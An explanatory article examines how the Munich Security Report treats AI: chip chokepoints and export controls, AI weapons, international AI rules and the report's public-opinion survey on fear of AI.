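# The Munich Security Report on artificial intelligence and technology security

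## What is the Munich Security Report, and where does AI appear in it?

The Munich Security Report is a yearly study of world politics from the Munich Security Conference (MSC), the February meeting where heads of government, ministers, military officers and company executives debate security policy. The MSC has published the report since 2015, normally just before the meeting. Most of each edition is about wars, alliances, trade and the rivalry between great powers. Artificial intelligence gets less attention, with a chapter on technology in some years and little more than a passing mention of AI in others. AI is also one of the risks covered in the opinion survey that is now part of every edition.

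### The conference and the people who attend it

MSC refers to both the annual meeting and the non-profit foundation in Munich that runs it. The conference turned sixty in 2024, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2024*. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador to Washington and London, chaired the 2026 meeting, which ran from 13 to 15 February. UNRIC's *Munich Security Conference Chair* (2026) covers his warnings before the meeting.

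The Munich Security Conference (MSC) is a forum for debate and has no power to make rules. Politicians give speeches, sit on panels and spend the rest of the weekend meeting in private. The MSC's *Annual Report 2016* records almost 30 panels and debates, 112 official side events and nearly 1,000 official bilateral meetings over one such weekend.

Officials make up a smaller share of participants at the Munich Security Conference than news coverage suggests. Of the 497 participants in 2015, 11% were ministers, 4% were heads of state or government and 3% were from the military, according to the conference's *Annual Report 2015*. The private sector and academia accounted for 18% each. More than a third of all participants came from Germany. The meeting has roughly doubled in size since then. For 2026, the organisers expected more than 1,000 delegates from 120 countries, including over 60 heads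 of state and government, according to Modern Ghana's *'Under destruction': Europe's future security in question at Munich conference* (2026).

Technology companies have been involved in the Munich Security Conference for at least a decade. Google, Huawei and Microsoft, along with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, hosted breakfasts, lunches and dinners on cybersecurity at the 2016 conference.

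### How the MSC makes the report

MSC staff write the report. *Under Destruction* (Bunde, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2026) lists a team of thirteen, with job titles in policy, research, publishing and design. Tobias Bunde, who edits the report with Sophie Eisentraut, is the MSC's director of research and policy and a professor of international security. They describe the report as a "discussion starter" for the conference, aimed at experts and the interested public. In 2016 the foundation handed out 1,500 copies at the conference and posted another 1,500 to decision-makers in parliaments, governments, the media and universities. Readers downloaded about 20,000 more.

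Much of the report's data comes from outside the MSC. The 2016 edition had nearly forty partners, including the RAND Corporation and the Pew Research Center, both American research organisations, and the insurers Allianz and Munich Re. The 2026 edition had far fewer, including three research partners. The Kiel Institute for the World Economy simulated how American tariffs would affect other economies, and the MSC charted the results. The other two were IDOS, a German institute for development policy, and ACLED, which keeps records of armed conflict.

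The main exception is the Munich Security Index, a survey that the MSC commissions itself. Pollsters ask people how serious they think each risk on a list is. The survey covers the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) and Brazil, India, China and South Africa, which the MSC calls BICS.

The MSC's staff read what governments, think tanks, companies and journalists have published, choose what seems to matter for security policy, and interpret it. They do no technical testing of AI themselves. A statement about AI in the report is therefore usually someone else's finding or the staff's reading of one, and a reader who wants the evidence has to follow the endnote.

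The Munich Security Conference (MSC) openly describes *Lose-Lose?* (Bunde, Eisentraut and Schütte, 2024) as an edition that "summarizes and interprets important (if selected) developments". The MSC went further in the disclaimer to its *Munich Security Report 2019* (2019), warning that it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the data and did not endorse every quotation or line of analysis it printed.

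The 2026 edition keeps the warning about accuracy but drops the sentence about endorsement. This fits a broader change in the report. The MSC presented the first edition, *The Munich Security Report 2015* (Bunde, Franke and colleagues, 2015), as an annual digest of statistics, maps and recommended reading. Recent editions argue for a thesis, and by 2024 the chapters had named authors. Jintro Pauly, for instance, wrote that year's technology chapter (Munich Security Conference, 2024). An argument by a named staff member is easier to assess than an anonymous collection of charts, but it still reflects the perspective of a foreign-policy analyst.

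### One theme, then the chapters

Every edition has a single theme, which also supplies the title. Bunde and Eisentraut wrote the 2026 introduction, which sets out the theme at length. The survey comes next, followed by chapters that apply the theme to regions or policy fields. In 2026 the introduction and the survey take up 23 pages each, and the four chapters take up ten pages each. Anyone who looks only at the chapter titles will miss about half of the main text, including the polling on AI.

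The editions from 2017 to 2020 were organized more loosely, as short pieces under three headings, such as "Actors", "Regions" and "Issues". Their tables of contents list no survey. When technology came up, it was one of the issues.

Whether technology gets a chapter depends largely on the report's theme. In 2024 the theme was that states increasingly judge their success against that of their rivals, and so end up with less prosperity and more tension. The staff chose four regions and three policy fields (economics, climate and technology) where they thought this was most pronounced. In 2025 the theme was the spread of power among more states, so *Multipolarization* (Bunde, Eisentraut and Schütte, 2025) gave a chapter each to the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, India and Japan, among others. That structure leaves no obvious place for a chapter on AI, although AI can still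 come up in the chapters on the United States or China.

The 2026 report is about political leaders who would rather demolish institutions than reform them, with President Donald Trump as the foremost example. Its chapters cover Europe, the Indo-Pacific, global trade, and development and humanitarian aid. In the foreword, Ischinger names technology as one of the challenges that depend on how Washington now sees the international order, but he says the staff chose trade and aid as their policy fields because the consequences had been particularly visible there.

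The 2025 and 2026 reports have no technology chapter, but that is weak evidence of how much the MSC's staff care about AI. Ischinger has more than once declined to claim that the topics left out of a report are unimportant, including in the foreword to the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2020* (2020). The omission still has a practical effect, because a minister who prepared for the 2026 conference with that year's report had ten pages on aid budgets to read and no chapter on AI.

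### Technology in the editions since 2015

The first edition covered the war in Ukraine, jihadist extremism, refugees and hybrid warfare (mixing military force with covert and political pressure). The second, in 2016, also covered the future of warfare. Technology is more prominent in the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2017* (2017), which has four pages on disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive) and two on innovation in defence.

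The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2018* (2018) has a chapter on cybersecurity but says little about AI. The introduction mentions AI in a sentence about arms control, which notes that efforts to limit weapons in newer areas such as cyber and AI have made little progress. AI also appears in a list of the year's top ten political risks, one of which is a "global tech cold war" between the United States and China over AI and supercomputing. That forecast is from Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy whose list the conference reprinted, and not from the conference itself.

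A year later, the 2019 report had a separate two-page chapter on AI, titled "Smarter Than You Think?". Its introduction also describes China's surveillance and repression as ever more effective, citing in an endnote a *New York Times* article on China's use of AI and cameras. In 2020 the equivalent chapter, also two pages long, covered technology and innovation in general.

The 2024 chapter, "Disconnecting the Gordian Node", is eight pages long, four times the length of either of those. It treats technology as a field where rivalry leaves everyone worse off. The table covers the editions from 2015 to 2020 and from 2024 to 2026.

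| Year | Title | Theme | Technology chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Collapsing Order, Reluctant Guardians?* | A failing international order with few defenders | None among the main topics |
| 2016 | *Boundless Crises, Reckless Spoilers, Helpless Guardians* | Erosion of global and regional orders | Some coverage of future warfare |
| 2017 | *Post-Truth, Post-West, Post-Order?* | Populism and illiberal states | Disinformation (4 pages); defence innovation (2 pages) |
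| 2018 | *To the Brink – and Back?* | Growing danger of war between states | Cybersecurity (4 pages) |
| 2019 | *The Great Puzzle* | Great-power competition and the middle powers | AI (2 pages) |
| 2020 | *Westlessness* | Disunity over what "the West" means | Technology and innovation (2 pages) |
| 2024 | *Lose-Lose?* | States chasing relative gains | Technology (8 pages) |
| 2025 | *Multipolarization* | Power spread among more states | No; chapters on single powers |
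| 2026 | *Under Destruction* | Demolition of the post-1945 order | No; policy chapters on trade and on aid |

Of these nine editions, only the 2019 one has a chapter entirely about AI. Elsewhere, AI is part of a larger subject, such as the contest over the advanced chips that AI systems run on. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off. Export controls are government limits on selling particular goods, such as advanced chips, to particular countries or buyers. De-risking means reducing a dangerous dependence on a rival's supplies without ending trade with that rival. These ideas also appear outside the technology chapters. In the 2026 summary's discussion of trade, Bunde and colleagues accuse China of using economic chokepoints as weapons.

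### Meetings and papers between the annual reports

The Munich Security Conference (MSC) continues its work on AI for the rest of the year under its Technology Program, one of five programmes alongside defence, global order, human security and sustainability. On its *Technology* page, the MSC says it has the programme because the ability to gather data and adopt key technologies has become decisive in the competition between democracies and autocracies. It then lists problems for policymakers, including keeping the information environment trustworthy, protecting digital infrastructure, securing the supply of semiconductors and preventing new arms races. AI has no separate entry on the list, though it bears on most of the entries.

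Much of the programme consists of meetings. Summits bring together up to 100 people from government, business, universities and the armed forces for a day or two. Roundtables are for up to 35 people and usually deal with a single problem. At one in Brussels in October 2024, participants discussed AI regulation and cybersecurity, followed by a late session on "tech sovereignty". The MSC holds many of these events off the record or under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. This may make the talk franker, but outsiders can learn little about what officials and executives told each other about AI.

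The programme also has a public side. On the same page, the MSC prominently features the February 2024 accord in which technology companies promised to act against deceptive AI content in elections. Their main worry was deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or images that pass for a real person's words or acts. The companies announced the accord at the conference itself, too late for that year's report. Every Munich Security Report has this limitation, because it goes to print before that year's conference. The 2026 edition went to print on 20 January, more than three weeks before the delegates arrived.

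The MSC also publishes briefs, analyses and special editions, which fill some of the gaps in the annual report. "AI-pocalypse Now?" (October 2024), by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler, is the one most directly about AI. It examines disinformation and AI in a year when an unusual number of countries held elections. Köhler also wrote the annual report's 2024 chapter on the Indo-Pacific, and Carr co-wrote the 2026 edition. The shorter papers therefore give more room to a single topic, but they come from the same small group of foreign-policy specialists as the report and don't add a different kind of expertise.

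The shorter papers don't regularly cover AI either. Bunde and colleagues list nine from 2025 at the back of the 2026 edition, and none is about AI. Their subjects include German leadership in European defence, the gap left by cuts to American aid, and the use of food as a weapon.

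## How does the report describe AI weapons and the technology contest between states?

Jintro Pauly's 2024 chapter, "Disconnecting the Gordian Node", covers computer chips, then digital infrastructure, and finally AI. All three parts apply the idea behind the edition's title, *Lose-Lose?*.

Cooperation can make two countries better off and still favour one of them. Suppose that trade in chips adds $50 billion a year to one country's economy and $80 billion to its rival's. If the first country's government cares about its absolute gain, it will keep trading, because the country is $50 billion a year richer. If it cares about its relative gain, it may stop the trade, even though both countries would lose income, because its rival gains $30 billion a year more and may spend some of that on missiles.

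Bunde and colleagues think more and more governments are willing to stop cooperating when others might gain more. They write that some attention to relative gains is "unavoidable" in a more hostile world, and Christoph Heusgen, who chaired the Munich Security Conference at the time, calls de-risking a necessary response. But they worry that one country's precaution will look like an attack to another, which will retaliate, until all countries are poorer and no safer. They say global rules on AI could suffer as a result.

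### Chips and their chokepoints

No country makes an advanced chip alone. Engineers design the chip with specialised software and ready-made circuit blocks that they license from other companies. A factory, or fab, prints the circuits onto silicon, and other plants then test and package the chips. Pauly uses the example of three-nanometre chips, the most advanced in 2023, to list the stages that a few suppliers dominate.

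| Stage | Who holds it | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit designs | UK and US companies: 90% | 2019 |
| Design software for cutting-edge chips | US companies: 100% | 2021 |
| Raw materials | China: 80% of gallium, 60% of germanium | Undated |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands: 100% | 2023 |
| Fabrication of three-nanometre chips | TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea: 100% together | 2023 |
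| Assembly, testing and packaging | China: 28% of facilities; Taiwan: 23% | 2021 |

These positions are not equally strong. A chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML has no other supplier, whereas one that loses access to Chinese packaging plants could in principle still use the other 72% of the world's facilities. Gallium also fits poorly in a list about cutting-edge processors, which manufacturers build mainly from silicon. It matters more for radar, power electronics and LEDs. Losing access to gallium would hurt Western industry and armed forces, but it would harm American AI less than the loss of ASML's machines harms China's.

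The events of 2022 and 2023 show how an export control at one chokepoint invites retaliation at another. ASML's machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep them out of China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration also restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to tighten their own controls in early 2023. China had no lithography machines that the West needed, so it retaliated with materials whose supply it controlled, announcing in July 2023 that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence.

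Pauly notes that other countries can extract the metals, but that new supply chains would take a lot of time and money, and that mining would damage the environment. The US tightened its chip rules again that October. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to protect national security with as little effect on trade as possible, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the US of "weaponizing trade and tech issues". Both countries added restrictions after the chapter appeared. In December 2024, a day after another round of US controls, China banned exports of both metals to the US. In November 2025, it suspended the ban for a year as part of a trade truce.

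China's other option was to make the chips itself. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, had been producing seven-nanometre chips for more than a year without ASML's most advanced machines. It used older equipment and multi-patterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error. Pauly calls the method inefficient and doubts whether SMIC could use it for five- or three-nanometre chips.

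Western governments were paying companies to build fabs at home. Pauly puts the EU's chips act at 43 billion US dollars and the American one at 53 billion, and says China and South Korea have spent even more. Companies announced new fabs in Europe and the US, but most capacity stayed in Taiwan. New fabs in Arizona or Saxony also don't solve the supply problems with gallium and packaging.

Pauly concludes that de-risking is sensible but expensive, and that rivals can hardly disentangle their chip industries completely. The list of chokepoints supports the second claim well. The "lose-lose" claim is weaker, because Pauly adds up subsidies but never estimates how much prosperity anyone has lost to the controls. Even a large loss wouldn't settle the argument, because supporters of export controls accept losses at home to slow China's military. The disagreement is about how much the controls slow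 it and whether that justifies the losses, and Pauly doesn't attempt that comparison.

### Rival visions of the internet

Pauly also discusses digital infrastructure. China has invested in 5G networks and undersea data cables abroad, and has proposed technical standards that would make it easier to monitor internet traffic. For years democracies bought cheap Chinese hardware without much concern, but in 2018 the US and others began to restrict it in their 5G networks because they feared espionage.

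The EU and US have found it harder to offer an alternative together. European officials worry about data abuse and harmful content, while American officials worry about how European rules would affect American companies. Participants from both sides admitted this at an MSC roundtable in Brussels in 2023. Many poorer countries refuse to pick a side, and may well copy the EU's rules to ease trade while buying Chinese equipment because it is affordable. Pauly argues that the EU and US must help pay for digital infrastructure in these countries if they want support for their vision. Little of this part of the chapter is directly about AI, but it is relevant to hopes for global AI rules. If allies struggle to agree on data protection, they will find it harder still to agree with China on a technology that both sides want for their armed forces.

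### Who leads in AI, and what the weapons can do

Pauly expects AI to be a key source of geopolitical power in the coming decades, but says it is unclear whether China or the US is ahead. According to the chapter, Chinese institutions produced 40% of the world's AI journal papers in 2021 and American ones 10%, but investors funded 542 new AI companies in the US in 2022 and only 160 in China. The EU and UK together had 293, which is one reason Pauly rejects the idea of a two-country race.

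Both numbers come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, and neither measures what AI systems can do. Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation, and counting start-ups leaves out the research inside companies like Google or Alibaba. Pauly was right to call the picture ambiguous, though better measures might have made it clearer.

The discussion of AI weapons is only about half a dozen sentences long. Pauly thinks machine-learning systems could revolutionise military capabilities because they can analyse masses of data far faster than people. Pauly cites a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI system beat a US Air Force fighter pilot in simulated air combat. Pauly also cites war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which swarms of autonomous drones proved essential to a successful defence.

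Both examples come from simulations, which limits what readers can conclude from them. The AI pilot had complete information about its opponent's position, which pilots never have in a real cockpit. The result of a war game depends on its designers' assumptions, such as how many drones would survive jamming. Pauly cites no case of AI in actual combat, although the full-scale war in Ukraine was almost two years old. Later evidence makes the air-combat example look less artificial. In April 2024, two months after the edition came out, DARPA announced that an AI system had flown a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

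Pauly gives about as much space to the dangers of such weapons as to their promise. AI models sometimes behave unpredictably, which can kill people when the model controls a weapon. If a weapon with little or no human oversight carries out an attack that would be a war crime if a person did it, it is also unclear whether the commander who deployed it, the operator or the manufacturer should be held responsible. These concerns apply to any weapon that selects targets by a process its users cannot fully predict, however AI develops in the future.

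The warning about chemical weapons is less precise. Pauly writes that malicious actors could use generative AI to obtain instructions for making them, and cites an incident database entry about an AI system that "invented" 40,000 toxic agents. In that case, researchers had changed a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. The model designed molecules but gave no instructions for synthesizing them, which is a separate and difficult step. The danger Pauly describes is real, but the case is evidence about designing toxic agents rather than making them.

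The chapter also has a chart, again from Stanford, in which AI incidents and controversies rise from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021. Pauly concludes that the problem is getting worse. It probably was, but over the same years more AI systems came into use and more journalists wrote about them, so the chart cannot show that individual systems became more dangerous.

### Can rivals compete and still agree on rules?

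Pauly ends by calling for a balance between "unavoidable competition and indispensable cooperation". Three recent developments gave grounds for hope on AI. EU lawmakers and governments had agreed on the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and restricts them accordingly. Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to share the results of safety tests with the federal government. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China, the EU and the US had endorsed a declaration on cooperating against AI risks.

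Only the Bletchley declaration was an agreement between rivals. The EU and the US had made the other rules for themselves. The declaration contained no binding obligations, and Pauly acknowledges that concrete international regulation still had to follow. A government commits itself to very little by signing such a text, so the Chinese and US signatures are weak evidence that either country would accept a rule that made it give up a military advantage.

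The three have since fared very differently. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). But the act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover the weapons Pauly describes.

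Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Bletchley summit led to further meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but none produced a binding treaty. China signed the joint statement in Paris in February 2025, but the US and Britain, the host at Bletchley, declined to. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek an international agreement on human oversight during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

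The best evidence for Pauly's view came nine months after publication. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two main rivals had agreed on a limit to military AI during a chip war. The limit was narrow, though, and neither side had shown any wish to let AI make that decision.

Competition doesn't rule out agreement, but Pauly gives little reason to expect it where states would have to give up an advantage. The chapter appeals to a "moral imperative" to regulate. But a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would want a way to check that its rival was following the rules, and Pauly doesn't discuss verification.

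### The gap between the US and China in late 2026

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind those closed models, so China leads among open-weight models. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger lag in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap between the two countries is probably wider than any of these figures.

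Pauly predicted that export controls would likely impede China's progress in AI. They may have done so, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy any chip they wanted. But the controls clearly haven't kept China far from the frontier. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who said it was one factor among several. Distillation gets around the chokepoints in Pauly's table because the developer benefits from chips that someone else has already bought and used.

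### The 2025 and 2026 editions

On its technology page, the Munich Security Conference says that the annual report "regularly" covers the subjects of its Technology Program, but the report has had no technology chapter in the past two years. In the 2026 edition, the chapters on the Indo-Pacific and on trade contain very little about the chip contest, though a reader would most expect to find it there.

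Randolf Carr's Indo-Pacific chapter mentions chips only in part of one sentence, which says that the Trump administration has chosen "comparatively accommodating measures" on semiconductor export restrictions and the ban on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. The chapter doesn't say what the measures were. One was a large change that Trump announced in December 2025, allowing Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Two years after Pauly described a US that was tightening its controls every year, Washington was selling exemptions. The MSC's report mentions this change only as a sign that Trump might prefer a deal with Beijing to backing his Asian partners.

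Carr writes much more about Taiwan. Chinese military aircraft entered the island's air defence identification zone 390 times in 2020 and 3,764 times in 2025. Carr treats this as a threat to Taiwan and to American credibility, but never mentions that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Readers can infer from Pauly's table that a blockade or war would stop production at the fabs that AI companies everywhere depend on.

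In the trade chapter, Julia Hammelehle and Nora Kürzdörfer describe the kind of retaliation Pauly warned about, though they don't discuss chips or AI. They write that China stepped up its use of chokepoints in 2025 with sweeping controls on exports of critical minerals, which hit countries all over the world and affected Europe's automotive and defence industries. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that renewed trade tensions could easily take another 0.3 percentage points off global output. Pauly's chapter gives no such estimate, though this one covers trade conflict in general, not chips.

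The 2026 edition's policy chapters don't discuss AI weapons either. Nicole Koenig, writing on Europe, says that around 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. She lists drones among the capabilities that European countries should agree to prioritise, but doesn't discuss how far AI might guide them. The introduction mentions AI only in passing, as the basis of a Norwegian institute's system for forecasting deaths in war.

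The omission follows from a decision to focus on the change in American foreign policy. Ischinger explains in the foreword that recent editions took a broad view of many countries' ideas about world order, but he considered this change so significant that the new edition should deal with "the elephant in the room head-on". Bunde gave a fuller reason at the launch in Berlin. diplo.news' *Of elephants and the desire for destruction* (2026) reports his argument that Trump had broken with three long-standing American beliefs: that international institutions add to US power, that an open world economy makes the US richer, and that cooperation among democracies is a strategic advantage.

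The choice drew criticism at the same event. Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, said it was "completely wrong" to see the US as the elephant in the room and that he didn't see "a world under destruction", according to Breaking Defense. Table.Media's *Munich Security Report 2026* (2026) observed that the edition gives less prominence to solutions to global crises. Neither criticized the report's lack of AI coverage. Ischinger did name AI among the topics on the conference agenda, and diplo.news reported that the MSC would set up an advisory board to alert it early to new technology.

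## What does the report's survey show about public fear of AI?

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), the survey in the report's 2026 edition, is based on a poll of 11,099 people in the seven G7 and four BICS countries between 5 and 25 November 2025. Respondents judged 32 risks to their own country, from food shortages and trade wars to particular states such as Russia and Iran. One of the risks was "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence".

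That item has climbed further in the G7 ranking since 2021 than any other. The MSC's opening commentary on the results deals mainly with the United States, trade wars, Russia and the environment, and doesn't mention the climb.

### How answers become a score

The MSC runs the survey with Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy that belongs to the advertising group Publicis. Respondents answer five questions about each risk:

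- **Overall risk:** how great a risk is it to your country, from 0 to 10?
- **Trajectory:** will the risk increase or decrease in the next year? There are five answers, from "increase a lot" to "decrease a lot".
- **Severity:** how bad would the damage be if it happened or became a major risk, from 0 to 10?
- **Imminence:** when is it likely to happen or become a major risk? There are eight answers, from "now or in the next few months" to "never".
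- **Preparedness:** how prepared is your country, from 0 to 10?

Kekst CNC converts the trajectory and imminence answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and reverses the preparedness scale, so that a higher number always means more worry. For each country, it then averages the answers to each question, adds the five averages, and doubles the total to give a score from 0 to 100.

In an invented example, people in one country give AI an average of 6.0 for overall risk, 6.5 for trajectory, 6.0 for severity, 5.5 for imminence and, after the reversal, 5.0 for preparedness. The sum is 29, so AI's index score in that country is 58.

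The survey's scores are index values, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58% of people are afraid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* (2026) mistakenly reported that 75% of Germans considered cyberattacks one of their country's most serious risks, when 75 was the German index score. The MSC publishes percentages separately. They show that 73% of Germans thought the risk of cyberattacks was imminent, which the MSC defines as expected within five years, and that 39% rated their country's preparedness below 4 out of 10.

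The five questions have equal weight, so dangers that people expect later tend to score lower. If Kekst CNC spaces the eight imminence answers evenly, "in the next 20 years" scores 4.3 and "now" scores 10, a difference of about 11 index points after doubling. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in the 2040s would add less to the score than someone who expects equal damage from a cyberattack next month.

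### Where AI ranks

The MSC combines the country results into one ranking for the G7 and another for BICS. Cyberattacks, an economic or financial crisis, and disinformation campaigns now top the G7 ranking, while climate change, extreme weather, and rising inequality top the one for BICS.

The ranks in the table are based on the order of the risks in the Munich Security Conference's charts and the changes printed beside them. The 2024 ranks come from the conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025), except the one for cyberattacks, which comes from Infosecurity Magazine. Each year is the year of the poll, and the results appear in the following year's report.

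| Risk | G7 2021 | G7 2024 | G7 2025 | BICS 2021 | BICS 2024 | BICS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous robots/AI | 29 | 22 | 17 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Disinformation campaigns from enemies | 12 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Between 2021 and 2025, AI rose 12 places in the ranking of risks in the G7 and 5 in BICS. Disinformation rose 9 places in the G7 and 5 in BICS, while cyberattacks rose 3 in the G7 and did not move in BICS. In 2021, people in the G7 ranked AI above only two other risks, the United States and the European Union. By 2025, they ranked it above a future pandemic and an aggressor's use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

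AI still ranks only in the middle of the survey's list of risks. People in the G7 worry more about organised crime, mass migration, political polarisation and other risks. In the BICS countries, AI had finished rising in the ranking by 2024 and then fell one place.

### Why AI rose

A risk can move up the ranking without anyone becoming more afraid of it, because fear of other risks may fall. In the 2021 poll, taken during the Covid-19 pandemic, people in the G7 ranked a future pandemic sixth. By 2025 they ranked it 24th, and that drop alone moved AI up one place.

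The survey's list of risks has also changed. Bunde and colleagues note that the pollsters added energy supply disruption in 2022 and divisions amongst major global powers in 2024, then dropped the coronavirus pandemic in 2025. These changes have no net effect on AI's rank in the G7, because the coronavirus had ranked above AI, divisions amongst major powers now rank above it, and energy disruption ranks below it. AI therefore rose 12 places by overtaking 12 other risks.

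AI rose five of those places in the last year, passing Iran, divisions amongst Western powers, and the use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. People in most countries considered most risks less serious than before. In Canada, only the United States and trade wars scored higher as risks than in 2024, and in Japan only cyberattacks did. AI's score therefore stayed the same or fell in both countries, even as its G7 rank rose. Its score may have risen in the UK and the US, where the scores for most risks rose.

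The MSC's description of its questions has also changed. According to the 2025 edition, respondents rated each risk's trajectory from 0 to 10 and said "how imminent" it was. According to the 2026 edition, they chose one of five answers on trajectory and said when each risk was likely to happen. If the questions themselves changed, some of the general fall in scores may be due to the new wording.

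A drop in other fears doesn't affect the results of a poll that asks only about AI. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks how Americans feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
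| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

The Pew Research Center's latest figures come from a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, as chatbots such as ChatGPT spread, and has changed little since. If opinion in the rest of the G7 followed a similar path, AI's rise to 22nd place by 2024 probably reflects growing worry about AI, while its rise of five more places since then is probably due more to a decline in other fears. Data from one country can't confirm this, but the explanation fits what happened in Canada and Japan.

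Neither survey measures how dangerous AI is. In the Munich Security Conference's own survey, people in the G7 ranked climate change first in 2021 and sixth in 2025, even though, as the conference points out, the costs of global warming were rising rapidly. AI could likewise become more dangerous while its rank falls, or less dangerous while its rank rises.

### What people mean by "robots/artificial intelligence"

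The wording of the item makes the results hard to interpret. It combines two technologies, and a person could be afraid of armed robots but relaxed about chatbots. It also names no specific harm. "Cyberattacks on your country" describes an event, so it makes sense to ask when it will happen and how bad the damage would be. With AI, respondents have to imagine the event themselves. One may think of losing a job, another of a drone that picks its own targets, and a third of AI systems that people can no longer control. A government would need a different policy for each, and the index doesn't show which one the public has in mind.

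Some fear of AI probably shows up in the scores for other survey items. A person who worries about deepfakes before an election may give a high score to disinformation, and one who worries about AI-assisted hacking may do the same for cyberattacks. But neither item mentions AI, and people feared propaganda and hackers long before generative AI, so the high ranks of these items are weak evidence about fear of AI. The disinformation item is also limited to campaigns "from enemies", which excludes false content from domestic politicians or from people who make it for money.

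Age groups also differ in what they fear, which is another reason to treat these fears separately. According to Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), G7 respondents aged 65 and over worry most about cyberattacks, Russia, disinformation and trade conflicts, while those aged 18 to 24 focus on economic crises, inequality, climate change and environmental damage. Kekst CNC doesn't name AI as a leading concern of either group.

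Experts show a similar pattern. In the expert survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), "adverse outcomes of AI" ranked only 30th among risks for the next two years, while misinformation and disinformation ranked second and cyber insecurity sixth. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as fairly distant, or as part of other risks. Both explanations could also apply to the MSC's respondents.

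AI ranks much higher in a poll that asked a different question. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third included the development of AI, putting it ahead of migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. In the MSC's G7 ranking, mass migration is seven places above AI. The two polls cover different countries, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. But Public First also had people choose a few top concerns, while the MSC had them score every risk on five scales. A minority with strong feelings about AI will stand out more in Public First's results than in the MSC's averages.

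### Comparing countries

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index* page describes the scores as absolute figures that readers can compare between countries. Such comparisons are doubtful because people in different countries seem to use the scales differently. In the 2025 poll, Indian scores ranged from 23 to 53 and German scores from 28 to 75. A score of 50 would make AI the third most serious risk in India but the 22nd in Germany.

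China is the extreme case. Chinese respondents' top risk, the United States, scored 38, and Germans scored 30 of their 32 risks higher than that. The Munich Security Conference advises caution with the Chinese results because people in an autocracy may not feel free to say what they think. The preparedness question is especially awkward because it asks them to judge their own government, and only 8% called their country unprepared for the threat from the US. Reluctance to criticise the government would lower China's score for every risk, including AI, and this would affect the BICS ranking because it covers only four countries.

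In each country, Kekst CNC's partners recruited about 1,000 adults from online panels and matched them to the population by gender, age, place of residence, education and income. Online panels miss people without internet access, who are more common in India and South Africa than in the G7 and probably have less experience of AI. The MSC gives a margin of error of 3.1%, and many risks have nearly the same score. In the US, ten risks scored between 53 and 58, so a shift of two or three points could move a risk several places in the ranking.

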